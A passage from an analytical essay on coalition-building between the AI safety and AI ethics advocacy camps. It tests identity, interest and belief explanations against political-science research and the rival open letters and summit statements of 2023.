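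If the argument is right, an ethics group hurts its own cause by appearing beside a safety group, even on a harmless bill, because doing so helps publicise the concern that displaces its own. Its interests would then explain its reluctance, even if it had no dislike of the safety camp.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the argument on the public in three online survey experiments. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines with opening text about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*,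 so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants in the first experiment then rated only what AI was capable of causing. Those in the second rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and those in the third rated all three. Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms did not fall. They rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, and a smaller rise in the third was not significant after correction for multiple hypotheses. Participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

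In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This weakly suggested distraction, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Effects on the perceived likelihood of immediate harms were also inconsistent, and Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction.

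This is good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and concludes from it that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes said more carefully in a University of Zurich announcement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

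The careful wording is right because the experiments differ from politics. A participant can rate every risk highly, but a legislative committee has a limited number of hearings and a foundation has a limited budget. The Lords' warning was about policymakers, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study, and five headlines are little exposure compared with years of campaigning. Ethics groups could therefore be wrong about the public and still be right about competition for money or legislative time. Predictions about alliances depend on whether these groups believe that such competition exists.

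Public opinion may also give safety groups a reason to take up ethics groups' subjects. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce sustained mobilisation, whereas concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigners, so they have a professional stake in the question. If they are right, a safety group that needs supporters has good reason to talk about present harms. It would then share more demands with ethics groups, but also compete with them for supporters.

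### What the record should look like

If interests drive alliances between the camps, four things should be visible in the record:

- Support follows a bill's content. Groups back bills that contain their published demands, and they change position when amendments add or remove those demands. A group that ignores a winnable bill containing something it has long asked for, at little cost to itself, is evidence against the account.
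- Alliances form under a shared threat. They should be strongest when both camps could lose protections they already have. If the camps fought the same threat separately although they could easily have coordinated, the prediction would fail.
- Alliances weaken when the threat passes. Groups should return to their own priorities unless another bill gives them a reason to stay together.
- Groups trade support. The clearest form is reciprocal support, in which each camp backs the other's priority bill as well as its own. If one camp kept endorsing the other's bills for years and got nothing back, the account would have trouble explaining why.

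Van Dyke and Amos call political threats one of the most powerful incentives for forming coalitions. They describe a protest at the University of California, Merced, after the 2016 presidential election that brought together groups for gay, Black, Latino and undocumented students, as well as the campus baking club. They also report that working together can create trust and commitment, which help a coalition last. An alliance that outlasts its original threat therefore doesn't refute the interest account, but one that lasts for years without serving its members' goals would be hard to explain by interests.

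Trades are hard to detect because the agreement may be private, and two endorsements can look like a trade when each group liked both bills. Two bills also rarely come to a vote on the same day, so one group usually has to go first and trust the other to return the favour. Heaney and Leifeld note that groups with many ties expect to deal with each other again, which gives them a reason to keep their word. The best evidence of a trade would be an endorsement outside a group's usual subjects, close in time to a similar favour from its partner.

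Shared interests also have no effect if nobody notices them. Van Dyke and Amos describe a strike by day-care workers in Berlin that feminist organisations never joined. The feminists were busy with other issues, and nobody with ties to both sides made the case for the strikers. Similarly, an AI group may stay away from a useful bill because it hasn't noticed the shared interest, rather than out of rivalry or calculation.

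### Calling anything an interest

Critics can object that the interest account explains too much, because any group's decision to join an alliance or stay out can be attributed to the balance of benefits and drawbacks. Research on lobbying has a version of this problem. Pritoni and colleagues found support for 11 of 12 hypotheses that weaker groups are more likely to join coalitions, but also for 5 of 7 hypotheses that stronger groups are. Both can be true under different conditions. For example, they suggest that a group may need some minimum of resources to join at all. But someone who chooses between the two explanations after seeing who joined can account for almost any result.

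Like the identity account, the interest account should be tested against evidence that predates a group's decision. Policy goals are the easiest interests to establish, because groups publish their demands. Funding is harder, but grant records and membership figures may show whether an alliance threatened a group's income. An analyst can identify members' stakes by asking who would gain or lose under the bill's clauses. The analyst should also say in advance which of these interests would determine the group's decision if they conflicted.

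Claims about reputation need the most care. Hojnacki counts the loss of a distinct identity as a disadvantage of joining an alliance, so the interest account can include a group's reluctance to appear beside a rival if there is evidence that members would leave, funders would withdraw or legislators would stop listening. Without such evidence, "reputational harm" is just another name for the identity penalty, and counting it as an interest would make the two accounts impossible to tell apart.

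## Shared beliefs as a third explanation, and how to tell the three apart

If shared beliefs explain coalitions, an ethics group whose staff think human extinction from AI is far-fetched will see little point in a law to prevent it, even if they like the people promoting the law. Political scientists have studied the role of shared beliefs in alliances since the 1980s, mostly in disputes over energy and the environment.

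### The advocacy coalition framework

Paul Sabatier of the University of California, Davis, and Hank Jenkins-Smith published the advocacy coalition framework in 1988. They designed it for disputes in which people disagree about both goals and technical facts. Sabatier (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, set out a revised version with Christopher Weible. It describes specialists, including researchers and journalists as well as legislators and lobbyists, who spend years trying to influence one subject in one place, such as water policy in California. It divides their beliefs into three tiers:

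- Deep core beliefs are about human nature, the relative importance of liberty and equality, and how much governments should leave to markets. People form most of them in childhood and apply them to almost any subject.
- Policy core beliefs apply to a whole policy area. They include whose welfare counts, how serious the problems are and what causes them.
- Secondary beliefs are about details, such as the budget of a programme or the severity of a problem in one locality. Evidence changes these more easily.

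In AI policy, general distrust of large companies would be a deep core belief. A view about which danger from AI is gravest, such as loss of control or discrimination, would be a policy core belief. An opinion on how many days a developer should get to report an accident would be a secondary belief.

Sabatier and Weible expect people to look for allies who share their policy core beliefs. When they also coordinate, even if they only watch what the others do and try to complement it, they form an advocacy coalition. Agreement on a field's big, long-contested choice, such as whether to drill for oil in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, may be the "stickiest glue" in a coalition. For AI, that choice may be whether to slow the industry down. The safety and ethics camps could be closer on this than their diagnoses of the problem suggest, since both include organisations that want to restrain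 the industry.

Wanting the same outcome doesn't always unite people. Weible and Sabatier found that recreational and commercial fishers in California both opposed marine protected areas but disagreed about what was causing the problem, and split into separate groups within the coalition against the protected areas. Opponents can also agree on details. Around Lake Tahoe, supporters of development and preservation might both accept limits on building where steep slopes erode badly.

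### Resemblance to identity and interest

Sabatier and Weible also describe a "devil shift", in which people see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they probably are. It happens because people remember defeats better than victories and interpret new information to fit their existing beliefs. The devil shift strengthens ties within a coalition and makes people avoid the other side.

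From outside, this looks just like hostility between groups, but the cause is different. In Cohen's experiments, a party's name changed students' opinions of a policy, whereas in the framework people disagree about policy first and become hostile as a result. If an ethics group refuses to endorse a safety group's bill after years of public argument, we can't tell from the refusal alone whether the disagreement or the hostility came first. It also matters whether the camps are two rival coalitions or two wings of a single coalition against the industry, because the devil shift would drive rivals apart but bring the wings of one coalition together.

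The framework overlaps with the interest account too. Sabatier and Weible cite research on offshore oil leasing in which self-interest mattered more to groups with economic aims than to groups with ideological ones. They also cite a study by Daniel Nohrstedt in which political actors gave up some policy core beliefs for party unity and votes. But Weible found that shared policy core beliefs were a better predictor than perceptions of power of who coordinated on marine protected areas.

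Most organisations in both AI camps have ideological aims, so their beliefs should matter a great deal. Those aims also make beliefs harder to separate from interests, because what such a group wants from a law depends on what it thinks is wrong. The two explanations predict different behaviour when a bill would achieve something a group wants but rests on a diagnosis the group rejects. For example, an ethics group might want the whistleblower protections in a bill that its sponsors justify by the risk of extinction. The interest explanation predicts that the group will support the bill if the protections are valuable enough, while the belief explanation predicts that it will hesitate.

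### Beliefs first or cooperation first

Allies may share beliefs because they have worked together. Marlene Kammerer and Karin Ingold tested this in a study of Swiss climate policy published in *The Politics of Environmental Networks* (Ocelík, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2025). They used three surveys between 2004 and 2022 to identify which organisations worked together, and coded the organisations' beliefs from their submissions to government consultations at around the same times. They then used a statistical model of how cooperation and shared beliefs changed to estimate whether shared beliefs led to cooperation, cooperation led to shared beliefs, or both.

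Organisations with similar beliefs were more likely to start or keep working together. The evidence that cooperation also shapes beliefs was less direct. Cooperation between two organisations did not by itself make their beliefs more alike, but an organisation tended to adopt beliefs that its partners already shared with others. Kammerer and Ingold concluded that beliefs and cooperation reinforce each other.

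They found no sign that policy core beliefs matter more than secondary ones. The estimated effect on cooperation was 1.18 for shared policy core beliefs and 1.38 for shared secondary beliefs, a difference well within the margin of error. This result fits the framework poorly, but it is encouraging for anyone who hopes the AI camps can cooperate on particular clauses.

Encode's move from the ethics camp to the safety camp raises the same problem of cause and effect. Revanur says that using ChatGPT changed her mind, which would mean that belief came first. But Encode was already working with the Future of Life Institute while its position was changing, so the alliance could have contributed.

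Beliefs may also be a poor guide to alliances when a subject is new. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) gives three signs that a policy field is young: the issue has only just reached the political agenda, few or no policies address it, and nobody is sure which level of government should deal with it. All three arguably applied to frontier AI in the United States in 2023. Ingold and colleagues expect people in such fields to have unsettled beliefs and to struggle to identify who agrees with them.

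Ingold and colleagues surveyed organisations involved in three young fields in Switzerland: fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel, food waste, and antibiotic resistance. They grouped the organisations by belief and measured the share of possible links that existed within and between groups. On food waste, the smaller group had 17% of the possible links among its own members but reported 25% of the possible links to the larger group.

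This seems to contradict the belief account, but the two food-waste groups had very similar policy core beliefs, so they had little disagreement to overcome. Fracking was the only case in which the groups' policy core beliefs clearly differed. Both fracking groups coordinated more with their own members than with the other group, at 34% compared with 27% for the larger group and 27% compared with 20% for the smaller. The AI camps disagree about which dangers are real, so fracking is probably the better comparison, although it is also the smallest case, with only 22 organisations.

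Political institutions also matter. *Coalition Opportunity Structures and Advocacy Coordination in Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies* (Satoh, Gronow and colleagues, 2025) compared 551 organisations working on climate policy in nine countries. Organisations chose more like-minded partners in countries where one party tends to govern alone than in countries where parties share power. Japan was an exception, because its organisations had the most like-minded partners of all despite its power-sharing institutions. The United States was not in the sample, and its federal system fits neither type well. Still, if the AI camps cooperate more in one jurisdiction than in another, the reason may be how laws get passed there rather than how the camps regard each other.

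### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed that scholars concerned with "near-term" problems of AI and those concerned with "long-term" ones could work together without settling their disagreements. This division roughly matches the ethics and safety camps. Stix and Maas borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same decision while disagreeing, or saying nothing, about the principles behind it. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They compare the idea to the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which people with incompatible moral doctrines accept the same principles of justice.

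Stix and Maas thought such an agreement was suitable when a disagreement was hard to resolve and both sides wanted to address an urgent practical problem. They thought AI met both conditions. Their suggested subjects included military AI, where activists and lawyers from both sides had already worked together, and AI-generated disinformation. They also suggested the use of AI to manipulate people's behaviour, which worries one side because of corporate surveillance and the other because a future government might use it to fix its values permanently.

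If such agreements are common, groups don't need shared policy core beliefs to ally, and the belief account is wrong or at least incomplete. There is some evidence from climate policy that groups with different beliefs can support the same measure. Kukkonen, Ylä-Anttila and Broadbent (2017), in *Advocacy Coalitions, Beliefs and Climate Change Policy in the United States*, analysed 1,410 statements in three American newspapers. Organisations fell into three coalitions according to their beliefs about whether humans were changing the climate, whether ecology should come before the economy and whether government should regulate. Their views on policies such as cap and trade, a market in permits to pollute, did not divide them in this way.

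A defender of the framework could reply that these agreements concern secondary matters, like the one about steep slopes at Lake Tahoe, and won't last. Satoh and colleagues expect "coalitions of convenience" between groups with different beliefs to be short-lived. Stix and Maas partly agree. They call their proposal a stopgap and warn that an agreement could collapse without notice because nobody has worked out its limits. They also worry that reaching one too early could cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy.

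Stix and Maas also warn that groups may agree only on something vague, such as that developers should act responsibly, which hides their differences without committing anyone to a policy. They contrast this with a certification scheme that requires particular safety tests. A joint statement endorsing "responsible AI" is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than joint support for such a scheme.

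### A rule for signing

The formula in the last section compared the value of a group's support with its cost. Adding organisational gain and the identity penalty gives a rule that covers more of the dispute. A group should sign if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* + *G* > *C* + *I*

The first term, (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V*, is still the value of the group's support. *G* is what the organisation gains from signing whether or not the measure passes, such as press coverage or a legislator's goodwill. *C* covers ordinary costs, including staff time and any income the group would lose. *I* is the identity penalty.

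Suppose an ethics group is deciding whether to endorse a safety group's bill. The numbers below are invented, and the points are an arbitrary unit.

| Invented case | Change in chance of passing | Value of the law | Organisational gain | Ordinary cost | Surplus before any penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable bill, close vote | 4% | 200 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Modest bill, close vote | 4% | 60 | 1 | 3 | 0.4 |
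| Valuable bill, certain to pass | 0% | 200 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The group's support for the valuable bill is worth 8 points (4% of 200). Adding the gain of 1 and subtracting the cost of 3 leaves a surplus of 6. If the other numbers are right and the group still refuses, its identity penalty must be at least 6 points. Refusing the modest bill shows only that the penalty is at least 0.4. Refusing a bill that is certain to pass is no evidence of a penalty, because the group had no reason to sign.

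Endorsements are the best evidence against the identity account when the bill offers little. A group that signs the modest bill must have a penalty below 0.4, so it hardly minds appearing beside its rival, whereas a group that signs the valuable bill could have a penalty of 5 and still find the bill worth supporting. Refusals are the best evidence for the identity account when the bill offers a lot.

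Nobody can measure these quantities precisely. If the group's support would raise the chance of passing by only 1%, the surplus on the valuable bill falls from 6 to zero and the apparent penalty disappears. Comparing two decisions by the same group is safer. If the group supports a bill under a neutral sponsor and withdraws when a rival takes over, the value of the law and the staff costs are about the same both times. The penalty must then be at least as large as the original surplus, unless the new sponsor also changed the bill's chances or cost the group money.

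The rule doesn't cleanly separate beliefs from interests, because a group's beliefs affect how much it values a law. An ethics group that dismisses extinction scenarios will place almost no value on a clause about losing control of AI. It might even count the clause as a harm if it expects the law to make those scenarios look more credible.

Beliefs can affect the other terms as well. Edella Schlager objected in 1995 that the framework didn't explain why people who agree would coordinate when they could leave the work to others. Sabatier and Weible answer that like-minded people trust each other, which makes coordinating easier, and that the devil shift makes defeat seem worse, which raises the value of winning. They add that loose coordination takes little effort and may suit groups that can't legally form a closer alliance. They acknowledged in 2007 that no empirical study had yet tested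 these answers.

### Measuring overlap

Comparing support lists is a rougher method, but it doesn't require guessing at anyone's costs. The overlap score of two lists, or Jaccard index, is the number of organisations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It runs from 0, when the lists share no organisations, to 1, when they are identical.

Suppose six organisations support a frontier-AI bill, five support a bill on algorithmic discrimination, and two support both. Nine organisations support at least one of the bills, so the overlap score is 2/9, or 0.22. Whether that is high depends on how many organisations could have supported them. If groups of six and five were drawn at random from 30 organisations active on AI bills, two or more organisations would be in both groups about a quarter of the time. With so few supporters, a score of 0.22 is weak evidence of cooperation.

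The score also depends on the length of the lists. If 40 organisations support one bill and 5 support the other, the score can't exceed 0.125, even when all 5 support both. It makes sense to also report the share of the shorter list that appears on the longer one, which would be 100% in that case. The score doesn't distinguish between kinds of organisation either. If the two shared supporters in the first example were trade unions, the bills would have an overlap of 0.22 even though no safety or ethics group backed both. An analyst should therefore calculate the score again without generalists such as trade unions.

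Some turnover is normal even within a stable movement. Kammerer and Ingold used the same index to compare Swiss climate networks over time. Of the working relationships that existed in either of the first two surveys, about 10% existed in both. The figure for the second and third surveys was 36%. Some of the change may have come from organisations that appeared in only one survey. Still, two AI bills a few years apart could have quite different supporters without any quarrel between the camps.

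### Observations that separate the accounts

The table compares what each explanation predicts in six situations, assuming the measure offers the group something it has publicly asked for.

| Observation | Identity account | Interest account | Belief account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camps make the same demand | Separate letters | A joint letter, unless separate ones bring more attention or money | A joint letter if they also agree on the problem, otherwise separate ones |
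| Each camp has a priority bill | Little reciprocal support | Reciprocal support when each has something to trade | Support only for bills that fit the group's own view of the problem |
| The content changes but the sponsor doesn't | Little change in support | Support follows the clauses that matter to the group | Support changes if the bill now addresses a different problem or remedy |
| The sponsor changes but the content doesn't | Support changes | No change, unless the sponsor affects the bill's chances or the group's income | Little change among groups that know the text |
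| The stated reasons change but the clauses don't | Little change, unless the new reasons mark the bill as a rival's | No change | Support changes |
| A common threat appears | Separate campaigns, unless the camps already shared a wider identity | A joint campaign that weakens when the threat passes | A joint campaign only if both see the threat in similar terms |

Changing a bill's sponsor is the best way to test for identity, and changing its stated reasons is the best way to separate beliefs from interests. Many bills open with findings about why the law is necessary. If legislators removed a finding about human extinction but kept every obligation, the bill should gain some supporters from the ethics camp if beliefs explain the coalitions, and no new supporters if interests do.

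This test has a weakness because readers can also infer from a reference to extinction which camp wrote the bill. Ethics groups might object to the reference because they associate it with their rivals rather than because they think the claim is false. One way to check is to see whether they object to the same language from a union or a civil-rights group.

How the two camps respond to a common threat is less useful for telling the accounts apart. All three can explain a joint campaign, and the camps might campaign separately only because they have contacts in different offices. Reciprocal support is more informative, but it may not be a trade. If a safety group endorses an anti-discrimination bill after campaigning against discrimination for years, shared beliefs explain the endorsement as well as interests do.

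To apply the belief account fairly, we also need evidence of what a group believed before it took its position. Lobbying documents are an imperfect source, because people write them to persuade. Kammerer and Ingold note that organisations may state their positions more forcefully in a consultation than in a survey. Policy & Politics' *Advancing policy scholarship* describes research showing that members of the same coalition can differ in how many of their beliefs they express publicly and how strongly. An ethics group that never mentions catastrophic risk may reject the idea, or it may just prefer to talk about its own subject. A group's older reports and mission statements are better evidence of its beliefs than a letter about the bill.

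### Interpreting silence

A group may stay silent on a bill for innocent reasons. It may lack staff, and many organisations are never asked for their support.

Suppose, in another invented example, that we think there is a 50% chance that a small ethics group is avoiding the safety camp. If it is, there is a 95% chance that it will stay silent on a safety group's bill. If it isn't, there is a 30% chance that the sponsors will ask for its support and, if they do, a 50% chance that somebody will have time to read the bill and approve it. A group with no hostility would then sign 15% of the time and stay silent 85% of the time. The group's silence should raise our estimate that it is avoiding the safety camp from 50% to only 53%.

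Silence is fairly strong evidence of hostility when it comes from a large group that has a policy team working on AI and that we know the sponsors asked to sign. If such a group would sign 80% of the time when it wasn't hostile, its silence should raise the estimated probability of hostility from 50% to 83%, whereas silence in the previous case barely changes the estimate.

Records of organisations' positions can be incomplete even when a government formally asks for them. The Swiss government consults parties and organisations before it legislates, and they know that senior officials will read what they submit. Yet Kammerer and Ingold couldn't find a submission from every organisation they wanted to study, partly because responding was voluntary and partly because the archives had lost some early records. They also report that organisations that declined their surveys often did so for political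 reasons, so silence can be meaningful, but researchers can't tell what it means from the silence alone.

Sponsors usually have to find supporters themselves, and they start with people they know. Roytburg and Miller's finding that safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together suggests that their advocacy groups may also have few contacts in common. If a safety group never approached any ethics groups, their absence from its list of supporters is no evidence that they disliked the safety group. If the safety group deliberately left them out, the identity penalty may have influenced its decision rather than theirs.

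An analyst can check whether a silent group was active on comparable bills, and can also look for emails or interviews that show whether the sponsors asked for its support. Without such evidence, the analyst should record the group's position as unknown and give more weight to groups that opposed the bill or withdrew support, because those groups at least knew about it.

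## The rival open letters of 2023

According to the identity account, the two camps will publish separate letters even when their demands are similar. They published separate letters throughout 2023, so the test of this account is how similar their demands were.

### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. The letter posed its worries as four questions, about machines spreading propaganda, automating away jobs, replacing humanity and taking control of civilisation. The ethics camp also worries about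 propaganda and lost jobs.

The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Prominent signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk. Others were harder to place in the safety camp, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, the robot ethicist Alan Winfield and Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The Future of Life Institute admitted in *FAQs about FLI's open letter calling for a pause* (2023) that somebody had maliciously added false names before the launch, but it vouched for the names at the top. It also acknowledged that some signatories didn't fully agree with it.

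Some signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause hardly agreed with it. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, and 37 contributed. Almost none of the 37 had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority didn't expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warned about. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and fellow computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons were wrong. The contributors signed because they wanted developers, regulators or the public to take the speed of AI development more seriously.

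The sample is small, and Struckman and Kupiec approached nobody who had refused to sign. Still, the belief account has difficulty explaining these cases, which show that people will sign a letter whose diagnosis they reject if they approve of its likely effect. An organisation might be more careful, since its members and funders would expect it to stand by the text.

On 31 March, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a critical reply. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper, had criticised the race to build ever larger language models. The title refers to programs that string words together without understanding them. The Future of Life Institute had cited the paper as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. But the four critics thought such language exaggerated what the systems could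 do and misled people into trusting them.

In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with several recommendations in the Future of Life Institute's pause letter but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They objected to longtermism, the view that protecting people who may live in the far future is a moral priority, and called it a "dangerous ideology" that ignores the actual harms of AI. They also described the institute as a longtermist organisation generally aligned with a vision of "radically enhanced posthumans" who colonise space, though the letter mentions neither posthumans nor space.

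Other ethics researchers soon took their side. On 3 April 2023, the research institute Data & Society published *AI Harms Are Already Here*, which referred readers to the harms listed by "our friends at DAIR", Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. Data & Society wanted government regulation based on people's rights instead of industry self-regulation.

### Comparing the demands

The table sets out what the Future of Life Institute and the Stochastic Parrots authors asked for.

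| Subject | Pause letter | Stochastic Parrots authors' reply | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to training | At least six months for systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No request for a halt | No |
| Audits | Independent audits of safety protocols, and a system of auditing and certification | Not mentioned | No |
| Provenance | Watermarks and other ways to identify synthetic media | The same, with explicit agreement | Yes |
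| Liability | Liability for harm caused by AI | Accountability of builders for what their products generate | Largely |
| Transparency | More transparent and interpretable systems, and official tracking of the most capable ones | Compulsory disclosure of training data and model architectures | Only in part |
| Who decides | New regulators, not "unelected tech leaders" | Regulation, with a say for the people AI affects most | Largely |
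| Workers | Institutions to cope with economic disruption | An end to exploitative labour practices | No |
| Research money | Public funding for technical safety research | Not mentioned | No |

The two sides largely or wholly agreed on provenance, liability and who should decide, three of the eight subjects. Dividing the subjects differently would change the count, but the areas of agreement would still not include a halt to training, the main purpose of the pause letter. Gebru and colleagues neither supported nor opposed a halt. They objected to treating the speed of the race as the only thing to decide, when racing was itself a choice that companies had made for profit.

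Where only one side made a demand, the other may not have opposed it. The reply by Gebru and colleagues didn't mention audits, but it was short and came within three days of the letter's release. That June, Gebru signed a statement describing research on how to "design, audit, or resist AI systems", so she probably wouldn't have objected to audits. The Future of Life Institute might not have objected to disclosure of training data either. A joint letter on audits, watermarks, liability and disclosure therefore seems to have been possible if the institute had given up its main demand.

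The reply also made the two sides look further apart than they were. Gebru and colleagues wrote that the pause letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" from AI, citing synthetic media and the concentration of power among other examples. Yet the institute had asked about propaganda and recommended watermarking, a proposal they also praised in the reply. They quoted with approval the letter's objection to leaving decisions to technology leaders. Their complaint was more accurate about workers and the unauthorised use of data, which the letter didn't discuss.

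An identity theorist would expect people to exaggerate their distance from a rival, but the devil shift that Sabatier and Weible describe could have the same effect.

### The extinction statement and the FAccT statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed. The statement proposes no policy, so signing it mainly expresses a belief, and it can't be compared with the ethics camp's demands.

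The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* mentions extinction but no present harm from AI. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), however, called it crucial to address the harms people were already experiencing. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned misinformation and disempowerment. These assurances may have reached journalists, but the signatories had endorsed only the sentence about extinction.

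A few weeks later, the executive committee and community members of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the ethics camp's main academic conference, issued a statement. They welcomed "the growing calls" for AI that protects the public interest and fundamental rights, pointed to their research on systems "of all levels of complexity and capability", and urged policymakers to use existing tools. They didn't mention extinction, longtermism or the safety camp. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, more than 150 people had signed by the time of the conference, including Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office. The total later passed 250.

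The names on the FAccT statement include Gebru, the computer scientist Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. But at least ten signatories had also signed the extinction statement, and five of those ten had signed the pause letter as well:

- Andrew Critch, co-founder of an AI company and president of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative
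- Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk
- Zachary Kenton, a researcher at Google DeepMind
- Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville

The other five were David Krueger, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Brian Christian, Nicolas Moës and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Kasirzadeh later worked with Gyevnár to compare the two fields' literatures. Baeza-Yates signed both the FAccT statement and the pause letter, though he disagreed with the letter. At the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Rotenberg signed the pause letter and his colleague Merve Hickok signed the FAccT statement.

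These names show that some people were willing to support both camps, but they are weak evidence that the camps accepted each other. People who sign an open list can't choose who else signs, and Gebru may have signed before Critch or Yampolskiy did.

Signatories also crossed between the camps mostly in one direction. Several people known for work on catastrophic risk signed the ethics camp's FAccT statement, but none of the four researchers who wrote the Stochastic Parrots reply signed the statement about extinction. If the safety camp was the more mainstream of the two, this fits the identity account's prediction that the ethics camp would be the more reluctant partner. The belief account explains it at least as well, because a safety researcher could agree with everything in the FAccT statement, while someone who considered extinction far-fetched couldn't honestly sign a sentence calling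 for its prevention to be a global priority.

### The UK AI Safety Summit

By autumn the argument had moved to who should advise governments. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was due to host a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent him an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, named the letter's organisers as Connected by Data, which campaigns for public influence over AI, the digital-rights charity Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC). The signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute.

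The signatories complained that the summit was a closed event, preoccupied with "remote" existential risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They were more concerned about people fired by algorithms or unfairly profiled for loans. In the full text, which the TUC published, they asked for "a powerful say and equal seat at the table" for the people most exposed to harm. They argued that dealing with present dangers would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and didn't reject work on future ones.

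The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees contains no trade union, and Amnesty, Open Rights Group, Connected by Data and DAIR are also absent. But it does include some of the ethics camp (AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute), as well as the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety.

The attendee list only partly supports the claim that large technology companies dominated the summit. It has 46 entries under academia and civil society, compared with 40 that are mostly companies. Most of the 46 were universities, research institutes and think tanks, so the government included many independent experts but nobody who represented workers. A count of attendees also doesn't show who set the agenda. According to DIGIT, Matt Clifford, one of the summit's organisers, attributed the omissions to limited space, saying there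 would be about 100 attendees and "very tough choices about invitations".

The TUC had an obvious interest in complaining, since it wanted a place for unions. AI Now's signature is harder to explain by interest because AI Now already had a place. It may have wanted more influence for its side, or it may have agreed that others should have been there.

AI Now then joined other attendees in a separate statement, which both ethics and safety advocates signed. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* lists the Algorithmic Justice League, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Raji as signatories, along with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank whose chief executive and head of AI policy had both signed the extinction statement. The group called for independent testing at every stage of an AI system's development and use, legal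 liability when things go wrong, and penalties that regulators could enforce. The Future of Life Institute had also demanded testing and liability in March.

The statement is better evidence of cooperation than the shared names on the FAccT list, because a small group of organisations issued it together. They prioritised laws against existing harms while accepting that the same work would help with later risks. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor the Center for AI Safety signed, although both were on the attendee list. They may have declined or not been asked.

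### Explaining the separate letters

The texts support the belief account most directly, because the critics named beliefs as their reason for objecting. *Risk and Harm*, a comparison of the Future of Life Institute and DAIR, likewise treats their differences as ideological and contrasts "existential risk" with "ongoing harm". Bristow and colleagues suggest that such a disagreement could turn into hostility because it affects whether people believe that those who fear uncontrollable AI are acting in good faith. Someone who considers the danger imaginary may start to question the motives of the people warning about it.

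The passage about posthumans and space is the best evidence for identity. Gebru and colleagues were judging the letter partly by its sponsor, as Cohen's students did with welfare plans. But if you think a sponsor's philosophy gives too little weight to people alive today, you might reasonably doubt how it would use the regulators it proposes. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how Gebru and colleagues would have responded to the same letter from a sponsor they trusted.

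It's also doubtful that the camps shared an identity before 2023. A commentary reposted by OODA Loop objects to calling the dispute a "schism" because the word implies that the two groups had once been one. If they never were, the separate letters of 2023 were not a break between former allies, and any shared identity as critics of the industry would have had to develop later.

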